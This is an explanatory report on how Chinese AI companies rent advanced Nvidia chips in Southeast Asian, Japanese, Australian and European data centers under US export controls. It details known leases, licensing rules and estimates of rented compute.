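# Chinese AI developers' use of overseas cloud compute under US export controls

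## What does it mean to rent AI chips abroad, and why do Chinese developers do it?

Chinese AI developers train and run some of their models on chips that US export controls stop them from buying. The chips, mostly products of the American company Nvidia, are in data centers outside China, especially in Southeast Asia, and the developers pay to use them over a network. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 but left renting largely unrestricted until 19 November 2026, when a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, took effect. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any foreign data center that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered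 in China.

### What a customer rents

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel, which make up most of the computation in building or running an AI model. Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Its Hopper generation includes the H100, from 2022, and the H200, from 2024, which the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes as essentially an H100 with more memory. The newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, is considerably more powerful.

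No single chip can train a large model. Engineers mount eight chips in a server, or 72 in a rack, and connect many of these units with a fast network to form a cluster. The chips divide one calculation among them and exchange partial results many times a second. The network matters almost as much as the chips, because a chip does no work while it waits for data from the others.

A renter uses the hardware without owning it. The data center's operator supplies the building, electricity, cooling and repairs. The customer's engineers log in from wherever they are, upload data and code, and run the job. A finished model is a file of numbers, so the customer can copy it to its home country and keep it after the lease ends. Lawyers call this business infrastructure as a service (IaaS), regulators use the term remote access, and the computing capacity itself is usually called compute.

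Model developers lose little by renting chips instead of owning them. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) judges rented compute more than sufficient for training the most advanced models and for most commercial work. Tan names autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions as uses that still require physical possession of chips.

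Developers need compute for training and inference. Training produces a model by repeatedly running a vast body of data through a cluster of chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers, typically for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model for users. Each request is small, and a company can spread millions of them over many machines in many places. Training depends mostly on a chip's arithmetic power, while inference depends more on memory speed, because the chip has to reread the model's numbers for each new piece of text it generates. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, is therefore much better suited to inference than to training. It has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but unusually fast memory, and *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, calls it arguably better than the H100 at inference.

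### Two units of measurement

Analysts usually measure mixed fleets of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought nearly 1.5 million H20s, equal to about 224,000 H100e, or 0.15 each. ChinaTalk acknowledges that the unit ignores memory and software, and it therefore understates the H20's capability.

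US regulators measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, the figure listed in the National Law Review (2026). According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the main US control covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if they meet a further condition. The H20's TPP is 15% of the H100's, or roughly 2,400.

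Figures in the two units convert only roughly. By TPP a B200 equals about 2.3 H100s, against the 2.5 that ChinaTalk uses.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The October 2022 controls restricted chips based on two criteria, arithmetic speed and the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data links on its A100 and H100, kept their arithmetic speed about the same, and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s within a year. In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security closed that route with a second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which set much stricter limits on arithmetic speed. The rule also restricted sales outside China to companies headquartered there, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.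 Nvidia then designed the H20 to meet the new limits and sold it in China until April 2025.

### What Chinese companies can buy in late 2026

| Chip | TPP | Multiple of an H100, by TPP | Position for buyers in China, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,400 | 0.15 | License possible; Nvidia no longer ships it |
| H200 | 15,832 | 1.0 | License possible, case by case; Nvidia no longer ships it |
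| B200 | 36,000 | 2.3 | BIS presumes denial |
| B300 | 54,000 | 3.4 | BIS presumes denial |

Since January 2026, US export rules have treated the H200 more leniently than the Blackwell chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. More powerful chips remained under a presumption of denial. An independent American laboratory has to test the eligible chips, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker sells for use in the United States.

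The US nonetheless approved the sale of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters, citing licensing data that a House committee released in November 2026. Far fewer seem to have reached the mainland, mainly because Beijing wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. China admitted its first H200s only in August 2026, under its own import licenses, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The US licenses apparently allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips, while some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, according to Reuters reporting carried in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

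On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang, who returned as chief executive on 23 November, still argues for selling to China and repeated the case to US lawmakers in early December, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

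Chinese chips fill only part of the gap. In the first half of 2026, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China against Nvidia's 678,000, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported by Baptista and Pan (2026) in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. But Huawei's chips are less powerful. Feith's *AI American Dream*, published by the Hudson Institute, puts Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's best. It also cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei's 2026 output, adjusted for chip power, will be 1–2% of American production. ChinaTalk's conversion is more favorable to Huawei, at about three-quarters of an H100 for each Ascend 910C, but it relies on specifications that few outsiders have been able to test.

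Even buyers willing to accept weaker chips have to wait for them. In late November, an analyst at Maybank told The Straits Times (*Jensen Huang is back*) that SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, was running at 98% of capacity and that the developer DeepSeek faced a wait of more than a year for the latest chips.

### Why a developer would rent abroad

The most obvious reason Chinese developers rent chips abroad is that the best ones are available there. A Chinese company cannot lawfully install a B200 in Shanghai, and smuggled chips carry legal risk and are not serviced by Nvidia. Nvidia does support the same chips in foreign data centers.

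Large computing clusters are also harder to build in China. Huawei can offset the weakness of its chips by connecting more of them, and the Hutong Research analyst Sigrid Wang told The Straits Times that its CloudMatrix 384 system rivals a 72-chip Nvidia Blackwell rack on some measures. But each system costs about $8 million and uses domestic chips that are already in short supply. A company renting out chips in Malaysia that could order from Nvidia had neither problem, at least until November 2026.

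An important reason Chinese developers rent Nvidia chips abroad is that they can keep using the software tools they know. Most AI developers have spent years writing and tuning code for Nvidia's programming tools, and moving a large training run to another maker's chips means reworking that code and finding new bugs in it. ChinaTalk treats the quality of Huawei's software as an open question.

Chinese developers would rent some chips abroad even without export controls. A Chinese company with users in Indonesia or Brazil can respond to them faster from nearby chips and avoid transferring their data to China.

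Latency, the delay as signals travel, does not seem to prevent Chinese companies from using overseas chips for large-scale training. In training, the traffic that has to be fast runs between chips inside the cluster, so it makes no difference if an engineer in Beijing waits an extra fraction of a second for a command to register. Tan also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have been training their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers. ChinaTalk thinks latency probably does rule out large-scale training overseas, but a reader replied beneath the article that it is no real barrier and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a likelier one.

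Trade figures are consistent with this. According to the National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips as controls on China tightened. Some of those chips were probably smuggled into China, so the imports are only a rough measure of the size of the rental business.

### Five arrangements that go by the same name

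People who write about Chinese companies "using chips abroad" may mean any of five things, and the law treats them differently.

Short-term rental from a neocloud is the most casual arrangement. A neocloud is a company that mainly rents out AI chips, unlike a hyperscaler, which is a large general cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. The customer rents some chips for hours or months, shares the building with other customers, and leaves when the job is done. These deals leave little public trace. ChinaTalk calls this the least understood part of Chinese access. It has heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing neoclouds for capacity but does not know how many neoclouds agreed.

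In a multi-year lease of a dedicated cluster, an operator buys the chips for one customer, sometimes with borrowed money, and gives that customer use of the whole installation. The customer gets most of the benefits of ownership without holding title to the chips. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years, which is long enough to use up a good part of a chip's working life.

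Some Chinese developers rent chips through an intermediary, which may own servers in someone else's building or only hold the contract. They often do this openly, using an intermediary that has the capital and Nvidia account they lack. One publicly reported case, mentioned by ChinaTalk, is ByteDance's use of a firm named Aolani Cloud. But the arrangement can also hide the customer's identity, and Tan warns that anonymous shell companies can obscure the real owner behind a rental.

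US export rules treat buying chips abroad differently from renting them, though news coverage often conflates the two. Since October 2023, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia has needed a license to buy advanced chips. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that this requirement covers any company whose ultimate parent, the firm at the top of its ownership chain, is headquartered in China. *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reported that lawyers saw the guidance as more a clarification than a new restriction. *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (Tech Times, 2026) raised the possibility that some firms had bought Blackwell chips without licenses during an 18-month lapse in enforcement, but noted that Trump administration officials disputed whether any gap had existed. Either way, a Chinese company needed a license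 to buy a Blackwell cluster in Malaysia, but it could rent an entire cluster from a Malaysian owner.

Renting chips inside the United States involves no export, because the chips never leave the country. The National Law Review notes that the November 2026 rule, as written, does not cover such rentals. Tan finds solid evidence that Chinese companies rent chips in third countries but very little that they do so in the United States, and suspects they avoid renting there because US agencies can more easily collect intelligence on US soil. That is plausible, but the evidence may instead be scarce because cloud providers don't disclose how much they rent to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk asked all four major American providers what share of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say.

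## Which Chinese companies rent, where, and on what terms?

The largest known renters are ByteDance, which owns TikTok; Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat; and the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba. They rent mostly in Southeast Asia, and Tencent also uses chips in Japan and Australia. None of the three publishes its contracts. Most of what is publicly known comes from Wall Street Journal or Financial Times reports that cited anonymous sources and were then repeated by other outlets. Only one arrangement appears in company filings, and the operator did not name its customer in them.

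| Renter | Operator and place | Chips | Price and term | Date and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Datasection, Osaka | 5,000 B200s | $135m a year, apparently for three years | July 2025; filings for the deal, unnamed sources for the renter |
| Tencent | Datasection, Sydney | At least 10,000 B300s | About $800m; term unclear | October 2025; filings for the deal, unnamed sources for the renter |
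| Tencent | Oracle, several sites in Southeast Asia | About 100,000, type unknown | About $7bn over five years, 30% upfront | September 2026, reportedly canceled by 4 November; unnamed sources |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | H100s; 36,000 B200s planned | Rent unknown; new hardware worth about $2.5bn | H100s since February 2025, B200 plan from early 2026; unnamed sources, on-record company replies |
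| ByteDance | Oracle, Malaysia | Unknown | Unknown | Current in November 2026; press reports |
| Alibaba | Non-Chinese operators, Singapore and Malaysia | Unknown | Unknown | Press reports |
| INF Tech | Indosat, Jakarta | 2,304 Blackwell chips | Rent unknown; hardware cost about $100m | Installed by October 2025; unnamed sources, on-record company replies |
| Unnamed developer | Unnamed data center, Malaysia | About 300 servers | Unknown | March 2025; people involved, a corporate registry document |
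| Moonshot | Unnamed party, Thailand | GB300 servers, number unknown | Unknown | July 2026; public allegation by a White House official |
| Moonshot | Neoclouds in Europe | Clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips | 30–50% more upfront than other customers | 2026, talks only; four unnamed sources |

### Tencent in Osaka and Sydney

Datasection, the operator that filed the paperwork, is a Tokyo company that recently moved from marketing services into AI data centers. In July 2025 it agreed to buy 625 servers containing 5,000 B200s from Giga Computing of Taiwan, according to its *Notice Regarding the Acquisition of Fixed Assets* (2025). The servers were for a planned site in Osaka, and within days Datasection had a customer for them. Its *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025) describes the customer only as "one of the world's largest cloud service providers" and gives the price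 as $135.3 million a year. Datasection made the deal through a partner, NowNaw Japan, and did not sign with the customer directly.

ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*, the fullest summary of the Financial Times' reporting on the deal (in Russian), values the Osaka contract at $406 million in rent over three years and says Datasection paid $272 million for the chips. For 5,000 chips running day and night, the rent comes to about $3.09 per chip per hour. It would cover the cost of the chips in about two years, not counting electricity, the building and staff.

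A second order through NowNaw followed on 3 October 2025, again from one of the world's largest cloud providers, according to Datasection's *(Change to Disclosure Items) Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025). ServerNews values a second deal at about $800 million and places it in Sydney, where the first 10,000 B300s were to cost Datasection $521 million. DIGITIMES also reports 10,000 chips for the Sydney cluster, in 1,250 servers.

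People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the customer was Tencent. As quoted by Wccftech, the newspaper reported contracts worth more than $1.2 billion for "a significant portion" of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwell chips. The Osaka and Sydney orders together match both the dollar figure and the chip count. Tan describes a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for 15,000 B200s. This seems slightly off, because about two-thirds of the chips appear to be B300s in Australia and Tencent may not have the use of all 15,000.

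Datasection has not confirmed any of this. Its chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, said, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," in a Barron's report relayed by Asianet Newsable. The company does say that the US Commerce Department and Nvidia approved its use of the chips, according to ServerNews.

The length of the commitment is less clear than the price, because ServerNews mentions both a three-year reservation for Tencent and a five-year contract with an optional two-year extension. It adds that Datasection can end the agreements if the United States changes its rules on China. Datasection did not seem worried about this, since it thought demand was high enough to find new customers within a week or so at worst. The company has kept growing, and by 18 May 2026 it was running 20,180 chips in Japan, Australia and Thailand, according to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU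 supercluster ambitions*.

### The Oracle lease that fell through

Tencent's biggest overseas lease was with the American cloud company Oracle. On 30 September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Tencent had agreed to rent about 100,000 advanced chips, to be housed in several data centers in Southeast Asia, for five years and about $7 billion. On 4 November the newspaper reported that Oracle had canceled the contract. Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026), which draws on both reports, gives the upfront payment as about 30%, or $2.1 billion.

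Neither company said which chips the lease covered, and Oracle rents out both Nvidia and AMD models. The price works out to about $1.60 per chip per hour. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in August that an H100 on a one-year contract cost $2.35 an hour, about 50% more.

A five-year term and a $2.1 billion deposit would explain part of that discount. The chips may also have been older than the Blackwell generation. Reuters' *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026) describes them as unavailable in China because of curbs by both Washington and Beijing. That description would fit the H200, which Washington licenses and Beijing has mostly kept out, but it is only a guess that the chips were H200s.

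According to the Financial Times, US officials had told Oracle that the deal worried them. Senior officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had also visited Tencent and asked it to support Chinese chips. The newspaper attributes the cancellation to the US pressure. If that is right, the US government stopped the largest known lease two weeks before it had a rule against such leases. A Malaysian or Japanese operator might have been slower to comply.

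ChinaTalk, writing after BIS issued its rule on 16 November, says Oracle canceled the lease. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, which appeared shortly before Nvidia's results on 17 November, omits the cancellation and still treats the lease as active.

The cancellation is the more credible version, because the newspaper that revealed the lease also reported its end. Bloomberg's *Oracle scraps US$7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent, FT Says* reports that the newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter. However, that newspaper is the only source for both the lease and its cancellation. Reuters could not immediately verify the cancellation, and Oracle and Tencent did not reply to its questions. The companies had never formally announced the lease, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is ORCL Stock Sliding Overnight?*

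### ByteDance and Alibaba in Southeast Asia

ByteDance rents mainly in Malaysia, where it has at least two suppliers. One is Oracle, which has several data centers there and is among ByteDance's main providers in Asia, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by Asianet Newsable. The number of chips and the price are not public. ByteDance's relationship with Oracle is older than the Malaysian sites. The Information, citing two people with knowledge of the arrangement, reported that ByteDance had been renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle for use inside the United States, and that the state-owned carrier China Telecom had sought a similar deal with other American cloud providers. These are among the few specific reports of Chinese companies using chips on US soil.

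The other supplier is Aolani Cloud, which investors including the Singapore venture firm K3 Ventures set up in late 2023 under a Cayman Islands holding company. Aolani has rented H100s in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. In early 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported a much larger plan for 500 racks of 72 Blackwell chips each, 36,000 in all. ByteDance wanted the chips for research outside China and for its overseas customers, who bring in about a quarter of its revenue. It was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

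The hardware for the Malaysian cluster would cost about $2.5 billion, compared with the roughly $100 million worth of equipment that Aolani told the Journal it was then operating. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, the first payments had reportedly been made, but it was unclear who was funding the purchase. Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips* treats the $2.5 billion as ByteDance's own money.

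A ByteDance subsidiary would have needed a US license to buy those chips but needed none to rent them, so it matters a great deal who pays. Aolani told reporters that its customers do not own the chips or have any claim on them, and that ByteDance would be one of many customers. Nvidia said it had no objection to the arrangement. But if ByteDance did provide most of the money and use most of the machines for most of their working life, the arrangement would differ from a purchase mainly in who holds legal title.

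Public reports on Alibaba contain much less detail, and none gives its chip numbers or prices. Alibaba and ByteDance both lease from non-Chinese operators in Singapore and Malaysia, according to Financial Times reporting retold by 3DTested, and Infobae says both still had large contracts with American providers in early November 2026. Head Topics' *Chinese AI Firms Seek Overseas Nvidia Capacity* says Singapore filings reviewed by Reuters show that an Alibaba subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, provided financing to Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company. Speedmatrix has links to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under US criminal investigation, which denies illegally diverting chips to China. The filings do not show that Alibaba rented chips from either company.

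### The 1.12 million chips that ByteDance and Alibaba tried to buy

ByteDance and Alibaba also tried to own chips in the region. On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released confidential data on applications to sell AI chips to Chinese companies. According to ChinaTalk, the documents show that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned all the applications without action. The requested total was more than 11 times the size of the canceled Oracle lease, and ChinaTalk estimates that the chips would have added about as much compute as Chinese companies now rent abroad in total.

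"Returned without action" is an administrative category separate from denial. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Licensing Data Report Breakdown for PRC Companies on the Entity List* (2023) lists five reasons BIS may return an application: the applicant asked for its return, an exception makes a license unnecessary, the goods are outside the Commerce Department's jurisdiction, documents are missing, or the applicant did not answer questions. The label does not show which reason applied to ByteDance and Alibaba.

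The result matched what the White House had already said publicly. In January 2026, while defending the decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said a large Chinese company could import the chips only for facilities in China and could not buy them to build a data center in Malaysia. The stated reason, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026), was to stop Chinese companies from using the chips to compete abroad with American cloud providers such as Amazon.

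The overseas applications made up about a third of all the chips requested. Applicants requested 3.4 million chips in total and BIS approved nearly 900,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* names four large Chinese buyers. Tencent did best of the four, with permission for 150,000 chips, which was all it had requested, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it requested. The returned applications for Southeast Asia may explain much of Alibaba's shortfall, though Business Today does not break the number down by destination.

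### INF Tech's chips in Jakarta

Smaller companies rent too. The best-documented case is INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health care. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the company had access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta.

Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. Aivres sold 32 racks of 72 chips, or 2,304 in all, to the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Indosat installed them at its own site and rented them to INF Tech. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, Indosat ordered the chips only after Aivres had found INF Tech as a customer.

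According to PC Gamer, Aivres's parent company is one-third owned by Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US government put on its trade blacklist in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers. ChinaTalk calls Aivres the US arm of Inspur. As an American company, Aivres could keep buying from Nvidia if it followed US export rules. It was also due to supply the racks for ByteDance's cluster at Aolani.

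The Journal's account of the Jakarta lease rests mainly on unnamed sources, but the companies commented on the record. INF Tech said it does no research with military uses and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, did not name the customer and said Chinese and American customers go through the same checks. INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, also heads an AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai, and people from the university reportedly took part in the negotiations, although only INF Tech signed.

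Tan thinks 2,300 chips would be enough to fine-tune an advanced model, which means adapting an existing model with a modest amount of extra training. Training a new one would take orders of magnitude more.

Tan also reports that at least 11 state-linked Chinese entities have sought access to restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. They may not have obtained it, and the technology may not have been a large cluster of AI chips.

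### Hard drives in suitcases

By March 2025, a Chinese developer whose name is not public had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 2,400 chips, close to the size of INF Tech's cluster. That month, four of the developer's engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training an AI model.

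Huang and Lin (2025) reconstructed the trip in *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases*, a Wall Street Journal article based on accounts from people involved and a corporate registry document. The company flew the data out because sending so much over the internet could have taken months. Its engineers had spent more than eight weeks in China preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because they expected large changes to be difficult once the data had left. They came home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the trained model's parameters.

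The company also changed the legal entity it rented through. It had first rented from the same data center in July 2024 through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year, as Nvidia and its vendors began to check more strictly who was using their chips, the data center asked it to rent through a Malaysian company instead, which both sides thought would attract less attention. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The engineers also split the drives among four suitcases to avoid making customs officers suspicious. On an earlier trip they had packed them all in one suitcase.

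Renting the chips was mostly legal, but Huang and Lin note that the layers of intermediaries made it hard to tell whether anyone was breaking US rules or guidance. The data center may also have feared losing its supply of chips as Nvidia's checks got stricter, which would help explain this much care. The Commerce Department did not warn American companies to take steps against the use of their chips to train Chinese models until May 2025, after the trip. Malaysia's government said it was looking into the reports, according to AFP's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025).

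Huang and Lin also describe a Beijing technology company that took over a lease of 200 AI servers in Malaysia. The data center had originally reserved the servers for an American cloud company.

### Moonshot in Thailand and Europe

Moonshot, the Beijing laboratory that makes the Kimi models, is the only renter a senior US official has accused by name. In July 2026 Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Blackwell-generation GB300 chips and was using them in Thailand, probably for training. Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026) reports that Moonshot did not comment at the time.

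The accusation against Moonshot does not make clear whether the company owned or rented the servers, and only a purchase would have needed a license. *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the allegation that Moonshot obtained the hardware illegally and accessed it remotely through an unnamed party. UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought access to Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe* mentions only remote access.

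Kratsios had not coordinated the post with the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Stanciuc. A few days later, BIS's enforcement staff began listing the countries where Chinese companies use Nvidia chips remotely and, separately, those with black markets for smuggling the chips into China. The public case against Moonshot is an official's statement that does not include the operator's name or the number of chips. It deserves some weight because the US government may have intelligence it cannot publish, but it is weaker evidence than a filing or a contract.

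CNBC reported in early November 2026, citing four people familiar with the talks, that Moonshot had discussed renting Blackwell chips from neoclouds with European data centers, in clusters of 8,000 or more. Two of the sources said Moonshot mainly wanted the chips for inference, and a third knew of interest in training as well. Moonshot clearly needed inference capacity, because it had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers in July so that it could serve existing ones. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* describes talks with at least one data center. None of CNBC's sources said that Moonshot had signed a deal.

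One of the sources said that under the proposed terms, Moonshot would have paid 30% to 50% more upfront than a customer from outside China. Neoclouds and their lenders wanted the money early in case Washington later banned the arrangement and left them with expensive chips and no one to rent them.

Nearly all the public evidence about Europe comes from Moonshot's talks. They show that Moonshot and some European operators were willing to discuss large rentals, but not how common such rentals are. Tom's Hardware reports that MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, also leases a significant amount of compute abroad, but does not say where.

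### Thin evidence from the Gulf

There is little public evidence of Chinese rentals in the Gulf states. No report of a deal there includes all three of the Chinese renter's name, the operator's name and the number of chips.

Some Chinese developers may want to rent compute in the Middle East. Huang and Lin wrote in June 2025 that Chinese developers were taking their data to places such as Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and that some people in the industry expected the Middle East to become more popular. Nvidia had just announced plans to sell hundreds of thousands of chips to Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. But all the examples in Huang and Lin's article are from Southeast Asia.

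Corporate announcements are no more conclusive. According to Forrester, Tencent has set aside $150 million for a data center in Saudi Arabia, its first in the Middle East, but this is a general cloud investment with no mention of AI chips. In February 2026, Datasection signed a memorandum with the UAE's National Pulse Group about AI data centers of 150 to 180 megawatts. japanir.jp's *Notice Regarding Signing of Memorandum of Understanding for AI Infrastructure Development* (2026) names no tenant, so it is weak evidence that Tencent is involved, even given Datasection's connection to Tencent in Osaka and Sydney.

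US licensing probably explains part of the difference between the Gulf states and Malaysia. Exporters have needed licenses to ship advanced chips to the Gulf states since 2023, and BIS can attach conditions to those licenses that keep Chinese users out. Until November 2026, shipments to Malaysia usually needed no license.

The US government has also pressed Gulf companies about their ties to China. In 2024 it made G42, an AI company in the UAE, sell its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, according to The Decoder. The sale was a condition for further supplies of Nvidia chips and for Microsoft's planned investment of $1.5 billion in G42. An operator that depends on US chips and investment would take a considerable risk by renting to a Chinese developer. Still, the lack of reported deals may partly reflect where reporters have looked.

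### Large tenants, long leases and Johor

The known rental market depends heavily on a few customers. DayOne, which runs large data centers in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from what it calls "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform", probably ByteDance, according to ChinaTalk. Datasection seems to depend on Tencent in a similar way. Either operator could lose most of its business if that one customer left.

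Reporters are more likely to hear about a $7 billion lease than about a startup renting 64 chips for a month, so the list of known renters is probably much less complete for small companies than for large ones.

Most of the large contracts run for years. The Osaka price fits a three-year term, the Oracle lease was for five years, and Tan puts the usual range in Southeast Asia at five to seven. The operators' costs explain much of this. Datasection and Indosat each bought hardware with a particular customer lined up or nearly so, and needed that customer to stay long enough to pay for it. The threat of a US ban then made operators want more money upfront. Such prepayments were part of the reason Tencent's capital expenditure rose 176% in a year, to about $7.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

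Chinese companies also feared a ban. In November 2026, before BIS issued its rule, a large Chinese cloud provider discussed whether to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad, and some companies contacted data centers about doing so, according to three people cited in a Reuters report carried by Head Topics. Smaller AI laboratories were considering it too.

The chips are concentrated in Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore. ChinaTalk searched data on large data centers worldwide from Epoch AI, a research institute, for overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants. Three data centers in Johor held about 94% of the compute at those sites. DayOne runs two of them, Nusajaya and Kempas, and Bridge Data Centres, backed by the investment firm Bain Capital, runs the third. Most of the rest was at an Oracle site on Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore.

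These percentages depend on which sites Epoch tracks and on ChinaTalk's judgment about who the tenants are. But the confirmed clusters elsewhere are small by comparison. INF Tech's cluster has 2,304 chips, and the two Tencent reportedly uses in Osaka and Sydney have about 15,000 combined.

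## How much compute does overseas rental provide?

Chinese companies probably rent about one million H100-equivalents (H100e) of compute outside China. That is between a fifth and a little over a third of all the compute available to them, depending on how analysts count the total. Both figures are inferences, because cloud providers do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, knows of no provider that shares this information with the US government either.

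Leases with public chip counts account for only a small part of the million H100e. Tencent's clusters in Osaka and Sydney, INF Tech's in Jakarta and the one Aolani planned for ByteDance in Malaysia total about 53,000 Blackwell chips. At 2.5 H100e per chip, that is about 133,000 H100e, and about two-thirds of that capacity was still only planned when the Wall Street Journal reported on it. The rest of any estimate comes from clusters whose size or tenant no company has confirmed.

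### Adding up the known clusters

The most detailed public estimate is one that ChinaTalk published in April 2026. Because the size of each cluster is uncertain, the analyst set a plausible range for each one and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picked a random size from every range and added them up. The median total was 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

The inputs vary a lot in quality. ChinaTalk set a narrow range for INF Tech, whose chip count has been reported, but wide ones for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia. The biggest variable was ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor. For data centers in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, ChinaTalk relied on tender documents and press reports.

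The weakest input is the multiplier used to account for undiscovered rentals. There is no direct evidence of how large it should be, and it strongly affects the total. If the known clusters came to 700,000 H100 equivalents, a multiplier of 1.5 would give about 1 million, and a multiplier of 2 would give 1.4 million.

A single piece of news can also sharply change the estimates from simulations like this. In a parallel simulation of chips smuggled into China in 2025, ChinaTalk raised its median from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after US authorities accused Supermicro executives of plotting to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

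Rented compute was the largest of the four lines in ChinaTalk's total:

| Source of compute, April 2026 | Median (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
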